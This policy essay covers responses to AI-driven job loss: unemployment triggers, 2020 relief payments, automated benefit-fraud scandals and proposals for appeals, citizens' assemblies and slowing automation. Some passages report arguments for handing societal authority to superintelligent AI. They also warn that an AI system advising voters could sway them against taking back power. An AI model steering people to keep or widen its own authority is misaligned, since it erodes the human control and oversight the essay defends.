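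Two bills from 2026 use the unemployment rate as their only trigger. Senator Ron Wyden's would let benefits last 52 weeks when the rate reaches 8.5% (Blake, 2026, *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears*). Representative Casar's would raise a tax on large AI companies as unemployment rises and use the money to pay for public jobs (*Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers*, 2026). The tax is a sensible complement, since a payment that grows automatically needs revenue that does too. Longer benefits help less if the old job never comes back. Equitable Growth's *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era* points out that unemployment insurance was built for temporary job loss, not for large structural changes.

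### The payments of 2020

The pandemic tested how fast the United States could pay a large part of its population. On March 27, 2020, two weeks after declaring a national emergency, President Trump signed a law that gave most adults $1,200 and added $600 a week to unemployment benefits. The federal tax agency sent the $1,200 payments. It already had bank details for many households, so the first payments arrived in mid-April, and by early June it had made about 159 million. People who did not file tax returns often waited much longer.

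The $600 supplement went through the states' unemployment offices, which received more than six million new claims in one week. The weekly record before 2020 was 695,000. Some states ran decades-old software. Congress had chosen a flat $600 partly because many of the states' systems could not calculate a percentage of each person's former wage. As a result, about three-quarters of eligible workers could get more than they had earned. Federal auditors found that states took 25 days on average to start paying the supplement and 38 days to start a new programme for the self-employed and others who did not normally qualify.

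From March 2020 to September 2021, the states sent out nearly 1.6 billion weekly payments worth $900 billion, according to AEI. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending, later estimated fraud at between $100 billion and $135 billion. The New York Post op-ed *Dem Policymakers Plan to Exploit AI Job Fears* (2026) warns that new benefits for people displaced by AI could lead to similar fraud.

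These events show that a legislature can act quickly. Congress decided in two weeks, in an emergency that affected everyone and that nobody could deny. It did much worse at revising the decision. The $600 supplement ran out at the end of July, and apart from a few weeks of smaller payments ordered by Trump, unemployed people got nothing in its place until Congress agreed on $300 at the end of December. A trigger would have prevented that gap. The simple payment to nearly everyone arrived with far less trouble than the one that required officials to check people's work history.

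### Software that accused people

Three governments used software to recover money from benefit claimants and harmed large numbers of innocent people.

| Programme | Main fault | People harmed | Time to correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiDAS, Michigan | Treated discrepancies in records as fraud | About 40,000 | 2 years to stop, 10 to a legal settlement |
| Robodebt, Australia | Spread yearly income evenly over the year | More than 400,000 | Over 3 years to stop, about 4 to refunds |
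| Childcare benefits, Netherlands | Demanded full repayment for small errors, and singled out foreigners for checks | More than 40,000 parents | More than 10 years to stop, with compensation still unfinished years later |

Michigan introduced MiDAS in October 2013. When a claimant's records did not match an employer's, the program sent the claimant questions, often to an online account they no longer used. If they did not answer within ten days, it could find them guilty of fraud. They had to repay the benefit, with a penalty of up to four times the amount, and the state could take the money from their wages and tax refunds. After the state stopped the fully automatic findings in 2015, it reviewed about 63,000 cases. It found that 85% of the fraud findings made by the computer alone were wrong, as were 44% of those made with some human involvement.

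Australia's Robodebt program went into full operation in 2016. It compared the income that people on benefits had reported each fortnight with their yearly income from tax records. Suppose a woman earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year and lived on benefits for the other half, when she correctly reported no income. The program divided her yearly income of A$26,000 by 26 and recorded her as earning A$1,000 every fortnight, including when she was on benefits. She then had to find old payslips to prove that she owed nothing.

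Government lawyers doubted in 2014 that this averaging method was legal. From 2017, a tribunal member repeatedly ruled against it, but the government did not appeal, so the rulings never became binding on other cases. The government stopped relying on averaging only in November 2019, shortly before it conceded a court case. A royal commission found in 2023 that the scheme had been "neither fair nor legal".

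In the Netherlands, a parent who could not prove they had paid a small part of their childcare costs might have to repay the whole year's benefit, which could be more than 10,000 euros. From 2013, the tax authority also used a self-learning program to score applications for risk, with Dutch citizenship as one of its inputs. Officials checked the highest-scoring applications without being told why they had scored high. The highest administrative court upheld the all-or-nothing repayment rule until 2019, and the cabinet resigned over the affair in January 2021.

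In all three cases, people wrote the bad rules and kept defending them after claimants complained. The Dutch rule predated the risk program and would have ruined families without it. Software made the errors easier to make, because nobody had to look at a person's file before accusing them. Current AI might have done better, since a model given the woman's file would probably have flagged that she had worked for only half the year. But the warning would have helped only if officials had acted on it, and Australian officials had ignored their own lawyers.

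### When everyone depends on the payments

If 5% of adults live on a benefit and the system wrongly cuts off one recipient in a hundred, the error affects one adult in 2,000. If 80% live on it, the same error rate affects one in 125. A smaller share of those cut off would then have a partner or parent with a wage to fall back on, or be able to take a temporary job until the office corrected the mistake.

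Software errors tend to affect many people at once and in the same way, unlike the scattered mistakes of a tired official. A faulty update could stop millions of payments. Recipients would know whom to blame, which makes protest more likely. A government could also abuse an automated payment system by cutting off its opponents within seconds, and this might look like another error.

A mistake that affects a majority, however, is hard to ignore. The victims in Michigan, Australia and the Netherlands were a minority whom many other people suspected of cheating. Had the same thing happened to most voters, the government would probably have backed down much sooner. Robodebt's error also could not occur in a universal payment, because the amount would not depend on income. The government would still have to keep track of who was alive, who lived in the country and which account was theirs.

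### The case for letting AI decide, and against it

The usual argument for delegating judgement to AI is speed. If 10% of the original jobs disappear each year and a law takes two years to pass, a fifth of those jobs disappear between the first draft and the vote. Kulveit and colleagues, who worry about people losing influence, also expect AI to spread faster than regulators can adapt. Mass unemployment might also weaken the institutions that have to respond to it, because tax revenue would fall and governments might not survive long enough to complete a response. They would then be slowest to act when people most needed help. An AI system could revise payments every week and would not have to win elections.

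Some of this is an argument for triggers, which are just as fast. Delegated judgement has an advantage over them only when something happens that the people who wrote the rule did not foresee. Such surprises are likely during an unprecedented transition, but they are also the cases in which it is hardest to tell whether the machine has chosen well.

Dean Ball, the head of strategic futures at OpenAI, questions whether it is a fault for government to be slow. He told the interviewer Robert Wiblin that democratic government is "sort of meant to be reactive", with people wanting something and the government responding. A system that acted before anyone asked would be quicker, but people would have less say in the decision.

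Taking part in political decisions may matter more once people have no jobs. Voting, arguing and serving in office would be among the few ways left to contribute something that counted for others. If a machine set someone's payment and no neighbour had voted for it, that person would have neither a job nor a part in the decision.

Delegation may also be hard to undo. Officials who no longer make decisions forget how to, and nobody trains their successors. Banks, landlords and firms would adapt to the system's way of running things. If the system also advised voters, or wrote much of what they read, it could influence whether they wanted to take the power back. A parliament could grant it authority for only two years at a time, but by the second or third renewal there might be nobody left who could make the decisions in its place.

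### The dispute of November 2026

Leaders of AI companies argued over such questions in public in late 2026. Ball had described a "silent consensus" in the industry that machines will replace people as the driving force of society. In his view, people share it because they think this outcome is inevitable, not because they think it is good (The Harvard Crimson, *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans*, 2026). An employee of a large AI lab told the writer Ruxandra Teslo much the same. Rule by a benevolent AI was not his preferred outcome, but he saw no other once superintelligence existed, and he feared human extinction more (Teslo, *Handing over humanity*, 2026).

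On November 25, Axios reported that many people at Anthropic went further. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) reports that some employees had come to agree that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. They argue that once AI can prevent disasters or cure diseases better than any person, refusing to let it do so will lead to deaths. They compare it to self-driving cars, saying that people ought to drive much less if the cars are statistically safer. Mills also quoted an earlier remark by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that society would want to turn "life-critical, safety-critical cases" over to AI. In a 2024 essay, Amodei had mentioned a possible economy in which AI systems would decide everyone's income, distributing resources by criteria that might derive from human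 values.

Others rejected a handover. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay" with one. Sam Altman of OpenAI called a gradual handover of society's future a "terrible idea". They argue that people should keep control of their future even if machines would make better decisions. Critics also told Axios that giving up some decisions is a slippery slope to giving up the rest.

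Amodei answered the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He distinguished between AI that governs a society, which he opposes, and AI that carries out a task from beginning to end, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug (Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*). He compared AI government to autocracy, which might also be more efficient but would not be legitimate. He thought it might make sense to slow or stop some uses of AI to limit job disruption, and accused rivals of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products" (Mills (2026), in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*). Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft agreed with Amodei, according to Constantin (2026), in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human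 free will’*. Axios stood by its report.

Hardly anyone defended AI government under their own name, and the public positions of Amodei and Altman are close. But Amodei's distinction between tasks and government leaves some cases hard to classify. Calculating what a claimant is owed is a task, and setting the level of a basic income is government. Scoring people for fraud looks like a task, but the Dutch program helped decide which families lost everything.

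The comparison with cars also has a limit. People agree that fewer crashes are better, so they can judge the machine by counting crashes. They disagree about how much the old should get compared with the young, and about whether a higher payment is worth slower growth. No statistic can show that an AI system has answered such questions correctly, though one could show that the system follows an answer people have given.

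Ball bases his case partly on the evidence so far, arguing that people who believe in the silent consensus would have predicted far more unemployment from today's AI than there is. He admits he may be wrong, and that if companies run entirely by AI began to outcompete human ones, many basic principles of liberalism might have to go.

### AI advises, people decide

AI could draft policies, forecast their effects and look for flaws, while elected politicians made the decisions. Politicians would gain much of the benefit of AI's speed and remain responsible for what they chose. Anthropic expects that if most income stopped coming from work, society would have to rely on "help we do not yet have" to respond, including help from more capable AI.

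The human decision could become a formality. An official who has to approve 500 recommendations in an eight-hour day has less than a minute for each. In the Michigan review, nearly half of the fraud findings with some human involvement were wrong. Politicians deciding on a few large questions have more time, but they may not understand the advice. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, whom Castro quotes, fears that within 5 to 20 years nobody will understand finance or politics any more. A parliament could ask AI systems from different companies to criticise each other's proposals. It would also help to require a written reason, in plain language, for every policy the government adopts on a machine's advice.

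### Appeal to a person

Even if software handles every payment, people could have the right to appeal to an official who can overrule it. This would be fairly cheap. If 200 million people received a payment and 1% appealed each year, about 3,750 full-time officials could handle the two million cases at three hours each. Displaced office workers could do this job well, and it would give them a role that others recognise.

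An error that affected a tenth of recipients at once would bring 20 million appeals and keep ten times as many officials busy for a year. People therefore also need their payments to continue until someone decides their case. American law has had a version of this rule since *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), in which the Supreme Court held that a state must give welfare recipients a hearing before it cuts off their benefits. The rule costs money when the accusation turns out to be true, but wrongly cutting off people who have no other income is far worse. Robodebt showed that individual appeals alone are not enough. If several people win for the same reason, the office should have to check every similar case.

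### Citizens' assemblies

A citizens' assembly is a group of ordinary people, chosen largely by lot to resemble the population, who hear experts, discuss a question and make recommendations. Ireland used one to consider abortion, which its politicians had avoided for years. The assembly of 99 citizens and a judge began work in late 2016 and recommended legalisation the following spring. In May 2018, 66% of voters agreed in a referendum. The process took about a year and a half. That is quick for such a divisive question, but it would be slow if a tenth of all jobs were disappearing every year.

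Citizens' assemblies suit questions about values more than calculation, such as how a country should share the income from machines or which decisions people should never delegate. Their members do not need to win elections and have less reason to please donors. But assemblies have no power of their own. President Emmanuel Macron promised to pass on the proposals of a French climate assembly "without filter", then rejected some and weakened many others. Voters may also disagree with the result, as in 2024, when Irish voters clearly rejected two constitutional changes that had grown out of another assembly's work.

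Assemblies held at the national level are too small to give people without jobs a new public role. In a country with 50 million adults, it would take 500,000 assemblies of 100 people for everyone to serve once, or 10,000 a year over fifty years of adult life. A town with 20,000 adults would need only four a year, and towns could hold that many if they had real decisions to make, such as how to spend a local share of the money from AI.

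### A pace people can govern

The alternative to speeding up government is to slow the change. If 2.5% of the original jobs disappeared each year instead of 10%, only 5% would go while parliament spent two years on a law. Brookings lists "brakes" on automation as a way to buy time. Anthropic would support government rules on the pace of displacement if unemployment reached about 10%, but insists that they apply to all firms.

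In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, Altman and co-founder Greg Brockman call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They want AI labs to agree on these limits and to have safeguards in place before each increase in capability, as reported by Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. Such limits might keep people able to understand and overrule AI systems, but they would do less to protect employment, because a system does not have to be smarter than everyone to replace a bookkeeper.

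A government also has to slow automation in time, and once unemployment reaches 10%, it may be too busy with other problems to do so. Rymon recommends "if-then commitments", which a society makes before it needs them. For example, parliament could decide now that firms will need permits for further automation once a certain statistic passes a threshold. Firms would then have a reason to keep that statistic down. If it were the unemployment rate, they could stop hiring graduates instead of dismissing staff, and many of those graduates would never be counted as unemployed.
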